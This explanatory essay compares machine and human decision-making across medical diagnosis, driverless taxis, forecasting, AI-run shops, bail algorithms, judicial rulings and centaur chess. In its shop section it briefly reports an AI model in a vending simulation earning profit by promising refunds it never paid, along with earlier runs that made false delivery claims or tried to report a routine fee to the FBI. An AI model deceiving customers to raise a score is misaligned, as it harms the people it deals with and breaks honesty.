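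In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) state formally that, for people and machines to complement each other, the person must have some chance of being right both when the machine misses something and when it raises a false alarm. This condition is easy to meet, since even a poor judge is sometimes right when a good formula is wrong. To benefit from those cases, the expert also has to recognize them.

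Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 750 right. Twenty of its errors are real broken-leg cases, and the expert corrects them all. She also reverses 80 other predictions because the cases seem unusual to her, but the formula was right in 60 of them. She therefore fixes 40 errors in all and introduces 60, which lowers the total from 750 to 730. If she had stepped in only for facts as plain and decisive as a broken leg, the total would have risen to 770.

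The older studies suggest that experts are not that selective. Sarbin's counsellors had a whole interview to find exceptions like the broken leg, but it did not make their predictions more accurate. An exception that keeps recurring can also be added to the formula as another variable. The objection is stronger when the rare cases are much more serious than the ordinary ones, because one missed emergency may do more harm than many small errors, while an accuracy score counts them all equally. A later section covers what happens in practice when people can override machines that are more accurate than they are.

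### Diagnosis

With the older formulas, people had to choose the facts and measure them. A language model can read a patient's file written in ordinary prose and choose what to ask next, so the division of labour that Dawes described is no longer necessary.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft study by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The diagnostician starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case provides only the information requested and makes up plausible results for tests that the original doctors never ran. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one, and the researchers add up the price of the tests.

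| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Microsoft's system using o3, standard setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| Microsoft's system using o3, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's system has the model play five doctors with different jobs. For example, one keeps a list of likely diseases, another looks for evidence against the most likely one, and a third vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.

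The physicians had a median of 12 years of experience, but their score of 20% is weak evidence of how well they treat patients. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the 21 doctors were generalists, that they could not use search engines or consult colleagues, and that the cases were extreme. In practice, a generalist with such a patient would look things up or call a specialist. The test also included no healthy patients, so it can't show how often a system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. And Microsoft was testing its own product. The automated grading seems a smaller problem, since physicians who checked 112 grades disagreed with only five, and in four of those they thought the grade was too strict.

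Real patients provide a better test. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1 model and two senior physicians the records of 79 cases from a Boston emergency department, as they stood at three points in each patient's visit. Two other physicians graded the possible diagnoses that each listed, and usually couldn't tell which lists came from the model.

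| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model was ahead at every point, but its lead over the better physician was only nine patients on arrival and three on admission, and chance could account for much of that. Two physicians are also too few to represent the profession. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency doctors mostly have to decide whom to treat first, what to do immediately and whom to admit, rather than name the disease.

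In another experiment, the researchers gave an earlier version of the model five written cases and asked what to do next. It got a median of 86% of the available points, while physicians with ordinary reference sources had got 34% in a previous study. This task is closer to a whole decision, but five cases are few, and experts wrote the scoring scheme, which raises the same problem as the evaluation of MYCIN. The word "superhuman" in the paper's title also overstates some of the results. The model had no significant advantage over physicians in how many of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss it included in its lists.

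Language models had been ahead of clinicians on published cases for some time. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), a model included the right disease among its first ten suggestions 59.1% of the time, against 33.6% for clinicians working without help. This research mainly lacks tests that follow patients over time. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares eight physicians with five AI systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it uses 150 simulated consultations in Polish, and it too calls for trials in ordinary clinics that measure patient outcomes. There is good evidence that machines can name a disease from a written record at least as well as many doctors, but the evidence on whether patients would be healthier if machines decided alone is much weaker.

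### Driving

Driving is better documented because cars have made the decisions themselves on public roads, and the results can be counted. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In 2025 its researchers published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that compared the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million miles, regardless of fault, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury-causing collisions between vehicles at intersections.

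The estimate for serious crashes is imprecise because such crashes are rare, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 39% to a 99% reduction. Deaths are even rarer. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each traffic death, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. Even with no deaths, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the human average.

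Waymo's researchers were evaluating their employer's product, and they had to estimate how many crashes involving human drivers go unreported. The company also chooses where its taxis operate, and staff can advise a car remotely when it gets stuck. The average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted people, so the taxis' advantage over a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller.

The taxis also have odd weaknesses. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about twenty times, sometimes after the company had changed its software to prevent this. Strong Go programs had a similar problem with rings of stones.

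### Forecasting

In forecasting tournaments, people and programs give probabilities for future events, such as whether a government will fall by a certain date. Organisers often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.2² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Because the events are still in the future, no person or program can have memorised the answers, which makes this a cleaner test than published medical cases.

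The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of forecasts by language models and people, including superforecasters, who had exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In October 2025, after adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. Models had already overtaken ordinary members of the public. The institute estimated that they would catch up with the superforecasters around November 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028. The main weakness is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison with newer models depends on the adjustment for difficulty.

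The forecasting site Metaculus has compared machines and people more directly. In its Summer 2025 Cup, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants. In a separate Metaculus series that year, a team of professional forecasters still beat the best bots. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so machines may now forecast better than they did in these contests.

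A forecast is useful for decisions only if its probabilities match how often the events happen. Margondai and colleagues cite 2024 research in which language models that stated their confidence mostly gave figures of 80–100%, whether or not they were right. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a town needs to know whether the chance of a flood is 80% or 30%, so a forecaster who is always confident is not much help.

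### Running a shop

Anthropic tested a more open-ended kind of decision in 2025 by letting its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. In this experiment, Project Vend, the model chose the stock, set the prices, dealt with suppliers and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, did the physical work. The shop's value fell from $1,000 to less than $800. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let staff talk it into discounts and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that would have cost it about $15. It also claimed for a while that it would deliver orders in person.

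In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had better tools and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money. But the model still backed a contract to buy onions later at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that American law forbids trading in onion futures. Around the same time, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded a similar system to give away most of its stock, including a PlayStation, and it lost more than $1,000.

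No person ran a matching shop in these experiments, so they can't show that a person would have done better, though it seems likely. The first version of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business released by Andon Labs in 2025, included one person, who played once. He started with $500 and finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, but in its worst run it lost money. Margondai and colleagues note that every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a failure and never recovered. In one, the model treated the machine's daily $2 fee as a cybercrime and tried to report it to the FBI.

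Models have become much steadier since then. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year in the second version. The company estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, although it didn't have people attempt it. It had instructed the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and the model made some of its profit by promising refunds that it never paid. A shop owner would probably not call those good decisions, even though they raised the score.

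### Where machines lead and where they do not

Clear standards alone don't explain the difference. A shop's profit is as easy to count as a win at chess, yet the early shopkeepers failed. The divide between mental and physical tasks doesn't fully explain it either. Driving is physical, but robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to figures that Margondai and colleagues take from Stanford's 2026 AI Index.

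Machines have done best where the same kind of decision comes up very often and people can record how it turned out. Parole boards see thousands of similar files, and Waymo's cars meet the same kinds of intersections millions of times. A household robot, by contrast, has to deal with a different kitchen in every home. Bail cases are common too, but when a judge jails a defendant, no one can record what the defendant would have done if released.

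It also matters whether errors accumulate. A mistaken diagnosis in one of the *New England Journal* cases has no effect on the next, but a shopkeeper who misremembers an order may base a week of decisions on it. If a system makes the right choice 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 choices without failing. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on AI research tasks in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32. That comparison used older models, and the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled at least every seven months or so since 2019, so people's advantage on longer tasks is shrinking.

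Shopkeepers also deal with people who gain when the shopkeeper makes a mistake. A customer who gets a discount by inventing a story will tell it again, and so will his friends, whereas a disease's symptoms do not change in response to the formula used to diagnose it.

Finally, as with bail, people have to set the machine's aims. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in Denver, where the police wanted a new type of bullet and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides called ballistics experts and argued over particular bullets. Two researchers instead asked policymakers what a bullet should do, and got three answers: stop an attacker, avoid serious injuries and spare bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each aim should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. The formula picked a bullet that stopped attackers better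 than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

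## How can decisions be compared when there is no final score?

A chess game ends with a result, but nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. This is called the selective labels problem, because the decisions being evaluated also determine which outcomes (the "labels") anyone can observe. Lenders have the same problem, since a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

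### What the jailed defendants would have done

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and jails the other 300. Of those released, 105 miss a court date. An algorithm would also release 700 people, but only 600 of them are people the judge released.

| Defendants | Judge | Algorithm | Missed a court date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Releases | Releases | 70 |
| 100 | Releases | Jails | 35 |
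| 100 | Jails | Releases | Unknown |
| 200 | Jails | Jails | None, because both jail them |

Of the people the algorithm would release, 70 in the first row missed a date, and an unknown number of the 100 in the third row would have missed one. The algorithm's total of missed dates could therefore be from 70 to 170, compared with the judge's 105. It does better than the judge only if fewer than 35 people in the third row would have missed a date.

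One way to estimate the missing outcomes is to look at released defendants with similar charges and criminal records. If 15% of them missed a date, then perhaps 15 of the 100 would have too, and the algorithm wins by 85 to 105. But the judge saw things that are not in the file. Some of these defendants may have told her that they did not intend to come back. If she jailed them for reasons like that, they are riskier than the released defendants with similar files, and the estimate makes the algorithm look better than it is.

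### Strict and lenient judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial way around this, using about 750,000 bail cases heard in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their method relies on the fact that some judges release many more people than others:

1. They trained an algorithm on released defendants, whose outcomes they knew. It predicted risk from the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, all of which the judges could also see. It did not use race.
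2. They sorted the judges by how many defendants they released. Which judge a defendant gets in New York depends largely on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges in the same courthouse see similar people.
3. They took the cases of the most lenient fifth of judges and had the algorithm jail some of the people whom these judges had released. It started with the highest predicted risk and stopped when it had jailed as large a share of defendants as the stricter judges had.
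4. They compared the outcomes of the people still free with the outcomes of those whom the stricter judges had released.

In the example above, suppose a more lenient judge sees 1,000 similar defendants and releases 850, of whom 145 miss a court date. The algorithm picks the 150 of these 850 with the highest predicted risk. If 60 of the 150 missed a date, jailing all 150 would leave 700 people free and 85 missed dates. The stricter judge also released 700 people, but 105 of them missed a date. The outcomes in this comparison are all known, because the algorithm chooses only among people a judge released.

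By this test, the algorithm chose better than the stricter judges. These judges picked the additional defendants they jailed from all levels of predicted risk, rather than just taking the next riskiest. Across the city, judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed a court date and 62.7% were arrested again.

The researchers' best-known figures come from a broader simulation in which the algorithm makes every decision. If it jailed the same share of defendants as the judges, crime would fall by up to 24.7%. If crime stayed at the same level, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people. "Crime" here mainly means missing a court date, the only risk New York law required judges to consider. The judges released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those missed a date. For every 1,000 defendants, the algorithm would have reduced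 the number who missed a date from about 110 to about 85 while jailing the same share.

These figures need stronger assumptions than the comparison between judges does. In the simulation, the algorithm releases some people whom judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved from the behaviour of released people with similar files. The comparison between judges supports those estimates for borderline defendants, whom some judges release and others jail, but it provides no evidence about people whom even lenient judges jail. It also doesn't test the algorithm entirely on its own, because the lenient judges had already jailed some defendants using what they noticed in the courtroom. The comparison assumes that lenient judges are about as good as strict ones at noticing hidden danger.

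The economist Ashesh Rambachan later tested whether any plausible preference, such as a strong dislike of jailing people, could explain the choices of New York's judges. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his estimate that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This supports the view that algorithms could improve some judges' decisions, but it doesn't establish that an algorithm should replace all of them.

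### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, whereas the New York researchers used old records. They tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and nine facts about his criminal history to score his risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release on a promise to return.

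The researchers chose at random which cases came to the judge with the score attached. The judge made every final decision. The data cover 1,891 first arrests.

Random assignment lets us compare the judge's decisions with and without the score, even though some outcomes are missing. Imagine two random groups of 1,000 defendants. About the same number in each group, call it N, would behave well on a signature bond. Without the score, the judge gives a signature bond to 600 of these people and needlessly demands cash from the other N − 600. With the score, she gives a signature bond to 620 and needlessly demands cash from N − 620. We don't know N, but it cancels out when we subtract, so we can tell that she needlessly demands cash from about 20 fewer people when she has the score.

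In the real trial, seeing the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate. She agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and in about 75% after seeing it. This fits the wider evidence. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research on criminal courts and concluded that AI has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

The score did worse when the researchers estimated what would happen if the county followed it automatically. No defendant in the trial had his bail set this way, so they could calculate only a range of possible results, but a range can be enough for a comparison. Of the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the score, the formula would have been harsher than the judge in 195 and more lenient in 89. Suppose 10% of the 195 were later arrested for a violent crime, twice the average for the trial. Cash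 bail would then have been justified for about 20 of them and needless for about 175. The outcomes of the 89 are unknown, but even if the formula was right about every one, it would have corrected about 109 of the judge's errors and made about 175 new ones.

This calculation gives needless bail and a violent crime the same weight, which few people would. Only about 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so by this measure a judge who gave everyone a signature bond would be wrong only 5% of the time, less often than either the real judge or the formula. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore tried different weights. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better if a needless demand for cash was at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who went on to commit a violent crime. For missed court dates, it had to be at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then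 missed court. Below these thresholds the data could not show which was better, and the formula was not clearly better at any weight. The trial therefore does not show whether the judge or the formula is better for someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as needless cash bail.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the difference comes from how many people each algorithm could select for jail or cash bail. Kleinberg and colleagues held the jailing rate fixed, so their algorithm could do better only by choosing different people to jail. The Dane County formula used its own cutoff and recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on about 25%. The county could move the cutoff without changing how the score ranks defendants. The trial is therefore good evidence against automatically following the recommendations at that cutoff, but weak evidence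 that the judge is better at identifying risky defendants.

The algorithms also differed. The New York algorithm learned complex patterns from hundreds of thousands of local cases, while the Dane County score adds up a few facts. Dawes showed that simple formulas can predict well, but not that every simple formula is better than every judge.

The outcomes were different too. In Dane County, some defendants who got cash bail paid it and went home. The researchers still counted cash bail as correct for all defendants who would have broken the rules on a signature bond, even if they would also have broken them after paying bail. The trial is not finished. The 2024 analysis used about 40% of the enrolled cases, and in the version published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues still present the results as an illustration of their method.

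They also gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, a language model from Meta. It too required needless cash bail more often than the judge did. The prompt called for cash bail if the risks were "too high" but did not define "too high", so the model had to set its own cutoff. Llama 3 is also much weaker than current models. The result mainly shows that asking a general model to act as a bail judge is not enough to make it a good one.

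### Predicting the wrong thing

The problems so far concern missing outcomes. An algorithm can also predict a known outcome accurately and still serve the wrong aim.

American hospitals and insurers use algorithms to decide which patients get extra help, such as more time with nurses. The aim is to find the people with the greatest health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm that predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than their health needs. Sicker patients usually cost more, so cost seems like a reasonable proxy, and insurers already record it.

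But cost also depends on access to care. Black patients had less access, and cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Suppose two people have the same illnesses, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $9,000 a year, while the other can't get appointments and costs $6,000. An algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would still rank the first person above the second, so making it more accurate would not fix the ranking.

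As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. If the disparity had been corrected, 46.5% of the patients who got extra help would have been Black, instead of 17.7%.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure. The algorithm would have looked fine if the researchers had only had bills, but they could find the problem because they also had medical records.

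Bail algorithms also rely on a proxy, using recorded arrests to measure crime. Some people commit crimes without getting caught, and the police arrest some people who have done nothing wrong. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, an algorithm trained on arrests may overestimate how dangerous the people who live there are.

### Aims left out of the score

Even a perfect measure of one aim can leave out others. Suppose a judge releases a mother of three who has a 30% chance of missing court and jails a man with no dependants who has a 25% chance. If only court attendance counts, the judge has made a mistake. But the judge may have decided that jailing the mother would do more harm.

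Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted-payoff bias. Where their data allowed, they checked whether the judges had accepted more missed court dates in order to prevent violent crime or to avoid jailing too many people from one racial group. The algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, along with racial disparities. When the researchers required it to release the same share of each racial group, missed court dates still fell by about 23%, nearly as much as without the requirement. So the judges either were not giving up accuracy for those aims or were doing so inefficiently.

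The court files did not record who would lose a job or a home, so the researchers could not test whether judges were protecting people from such losses. A supporter of the algorithm could reasonably reply that judges should not have weighed those losses, because New York law required judges to consider only whether defendants would return to court. But that is a claim about what judges should aim at, and the bail data can't show whether it is right.

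### When people disagree about what good judging is

People judging bail decisions can at least agree that missed court dates are bad, but when the standards are vague, they may disagree about whether a given influence makes a decision better or worse.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in an imaginary war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court's ruling followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, whereas the judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent. Students who had taken part in the earlier experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

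Whether GPT-4o did better than the judges depends on one's theory of judging. A formalist thinks judges should apply the law to the facts in the same way whoever the parties are. By that standard, GPT-4o and the students did better than the judges. A legal realist thinks the rules often don't settle a case and a good judge also considers whether the result is fair. On this view, the judges' response to the defendant may reflect something they had learned from experience and the students had not. A *Washington Post* column reprinted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* notes that the result shows the judges' fallibility, their wisdom, or perhaps both.

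The experiment can't show which. It was also small, with about eight judges for each version, and the judges knew that no real person's freedom was at stake. A larger experiment with newer models would show more reliably how machines and judges differ, but it would not resolve the disagreement about good judging. Posner does not expect language models to replace judges soon, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on his lecture about AI in the courts.

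*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) instead uses the average of the judges' sentences as the standard. Every language model in the study came closer to that average than the judges did. The paper argues that, although nobody knows the correct sentence, a model closer to the average is also closer to any plausible correct answer.

A model that is closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves are doesn't necessarily make better decisions. Suppose four judges sentence the same offender to 20, 30, 40 and 50 months. The average is 35 months, and the judges are 10 months away from it on average. A model that gives 40 months is 5 months away. If the right sentence is 36 months, the model is off by 4 months and the judges by 10 on average, so the model does better. If the right sentence is 20 months, the model is off by 20 months and the judges by 15 on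 average, so the model does worse. Using the average as the standard works well if the judges' errors mostly cancel out, but not if judges as a group are too harsh or too lenient. The evaluation of MYCIN had much the same limit.

Consistency still has some value. If one offender gets 20 months and another gets 50 for the same crime in the same circumstances, at least one of them has a legitimate complaint. A model that always gave 40 months would remove the inequality, but it would also double the first offender's sentence.

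Some judges and legal scholars hope that language models can make judging more objective by providing empirical evidence of what the words of a law mean. Pruss and Allen call this a false promise in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. At the very least, someone would still have to choose the model and the question, and a judge who disliked the first answer could rephrase the question.

### What a claim of better decisions has to state

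A claim that a machine decides better has to include what the researchers assumed about the outcomes nobody saw, as well as the aim, the cases and the comparison. For the New York study, a complete claim would be something like: "If an algorithm had decided bail in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and had jailed as many people as the judges did, up to a quarter fewer defendants would have missed court, assuming the jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files." This is much longer than "algorithms are better than judges at bail", but a critic can check or dispute each part.

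The Dane County result should be worded differently: "For first arrests in one Wisconsin county, following a particular formula at its existing cutoff would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions." The two statements are compatible, but shortening them to "the algorithm wins" and "the judge wins" makes them contradict each other. Nobody can complete such a statement for the war crimes appeal without first deciding whether a judge should feel sympathy for the defendant.

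## Does a person improve a better machine's decisions?

A strong machine with a person watching over it can make worse decisions than the machine alone. The person can leave the machine's good decisions as they are, but she can also replace them with bad ones, so whether she helps has to be measured.

Let P(H) be the share of cases that a person gets right alone, P(A) the share that the machine gets right alone, and P(H+A) the share that they get right together. Then:

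augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Augmentation is positive if the person does better with the machine than without it. Synergy is positive only if the two together do better than whichever of them is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, illustrate the difference with two tasks from the same research project:

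| Task | Person | Machine | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

If a travel website gave its staff the review-checking program, they would become much more accurate, but the website would still catch more fakes if the program worked alone. Augmentation is the more useful measure when a person has to decide anyway, for example because a law requires it, and synergy is more useful when the choice is between a machine alone and a machine with a supervisor.

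### Centaur chess

The best-known case for synergy comes from chess. In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played six games against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called Advanced Chess, which let both players consult a computer during play. The match ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in faster games without computers. Because both players could use the machines to avoid tactical oversights, Kasparov lost much of his usual advantage.

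From 2005, online freestyle chess tournaments were open to any combination of people and engines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first one with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov credited their process, meaning how they directed their computers and chose which positions to examine more deeply. He concluded that weak players with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer, or a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

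One tournament is not much evidence for such a general rule. But *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that centaurs consistently took first place in the eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, even though engines were already stronger than people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023), which compared tournaments with and without engines, also found some support for Kasparov's view. Being good at ordinary chess did not make someone better at playing with an engine, and sometimes went with worse results. Some people were still consistently better at it than others, so working well with an engine seems to be a separate skill.

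Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated centaurs to find out what this skill might involve. In place of the person, they used Maia, a neural network trained to imitate human players, at the level of a strong amateur. They paired it with a version of Leela Chess Zero that was about as strong but had trained only through self-play. Whenever the two programs selected different moves, a "manager" chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against a weak setting of Stockfish.

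| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| A strong engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| A network trained to tell which partner would do better | 0.54 |
| A manager that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

The strong engine would have scored 0.94 playing its own moves, but as a manager it did worse than a network that had not been given the rules of chess. One likely reason is that the engine evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. Maia and Leela had to play the remaining moves, and a brilliant move was of little use if they couldn't follow it up.

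The last row of the table shows how much the partners could have gained from each other if the manager had always known whom to trust. Shoresh and Loewenstein then gave Maia stronger partners. With a somewhat stronger Leela, the realistic managers still achieved synergy, but with much stronger versions only the simulating manager did. Even a much weaker player therefore sometimes has the better move, but it is hard to recognise when.

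### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess provides a longer record with real people. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. Before engines were strong, games often ended in a win rather than a draw. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses.

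Wins have since become rare. ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* shows that in the final that began in 2009, the player in 16th place out of 17 lost six of his 16 games. ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* shows that in the final that began in 2015, the last-placed player lost only three. In the 32nd final, which ended in 2022, 17 of the 136 games were decisive, and one man lost 13 of those. A poster in the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* checked a couple of his losses with Stockfish and found that the final positions were even, so he had probably stopped playing for reasons unrelated to his positions. Of the 120 games the other 16 players played against each other, 4 were decisive.

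More recent events have been even closer. In a 15-player tournament that finished in January 2023, only one of the 105 games had a winner, judging by the ICCF table. In the final of the 23rd World Cup, which finished in July 2026, the two lowest players lost eight games between them, but ICCF records six of those as losses on time. A user in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no decisive games in the 33rd world championship final, though this is not the federation's count. During that final, a poster in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* predicted that any win would come from somebody miscopying the engine's move.

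Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, thinks people still contribute. His main example in Edwards (2023), *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, is a game that began in 2017, in which he moved a bishop to a square that engines had rejected for days because the move seemed to lose a piece. When he made the engine search further along that line, it evaluated his position as winning. He contributed by directing the engine's search rather than overruling its result. He also told an interviewer, in Carter (2023), *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, that computers "remain miserable planners" when the pawns are locked in place.

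However, that game predates Stockfish's neural network, and Edwards won only two games in the final, one of them against the man who lost 13. The Lichess users disagree about whether people still matter. One says the only decisive game in a 2024 qualifying event came from a terrible move that was not among the engine's top five suggestions.

Draws can't settle the argument, because chess is probably a draw with good play. Two centaurs could both be better than their engines and still draw every game. A better test would have centaurs play the same engines running alone on equally fast computers, starting from slightly unbalanced positions so that small differences in strength could decide games. Researchers have largely left the question open. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 lines of recent chess research and found relatively little on human–AI collaboration.

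### What 106 experiments found

There are many more direct comparisons outside chess. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that tested people alone, a machine alone and the two together on the same task. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 separate results.

They compared the results using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If a test's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

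| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with machine, against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with machine, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the machine was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where the person was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

On average, there was augmentation but no synergy. The last two rows matter most for machines that decide better than people. People who were better than the machine did better still with its help, but people who were worse than the machine made its results worse. Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference.

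Synergy also varied with the type of task. It was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The second figure is based on only 34 results, so the true value could be zero.

These averages are imperfect predictors. About 98% of the variation in the synergy results came from real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error, with some teams doing much better than −0.23 and others much worse. There were also signs that researchers were more likely to publish results showing augmentation, so +0.64 may be too high. Comparing teams with the "better" partner is slightly unfair too, because that partner was whichever scored higher, and in a small experiment the higher score is partly luck. Margondai and colleagues add that most of the machines were simple classifiers, which sort cases into categories, rather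 than today's language models.

### When overriding pays

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the person saw the machine's output and then made the final decision. The result therefore depended on which of the machine's decisions people changed.

Suppose a machine is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a person reverses 10 of its answers. Each reversal of a wrong answer adds one correct answer, and each reversal of a right one removes one. If k of the 10 answers were wrong, the number of correct answers becomes:

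90 + k − (10 − k) = 80 + 2k

If only 1 of the 10 answers she overrides was wrong, accuracy falls to 82%. We would expect the same result if she had picked the 10 at random, because one in ten of the machine's answers is wrong. She breaks even if 5 of the 10 were wrong, so to improve accuracy she needs to pick cases in which the machine is wrong more than half the time.

This is hard even for someone who is good at the task. Suppose the machine gets 90 of 100 cases right, she gets 80 right on her own, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in about 26 cases. She will be right in 8 of these (80% of the machine's 10 errors) and the machine will be right in the other 18 (20% of the 90 cases it got right). If she follows her own view every time, the pair gets 80 cases right, the same as she would alone. She has to overrule the machine in most of the 8 cases and accept its answer in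 most of the 18.

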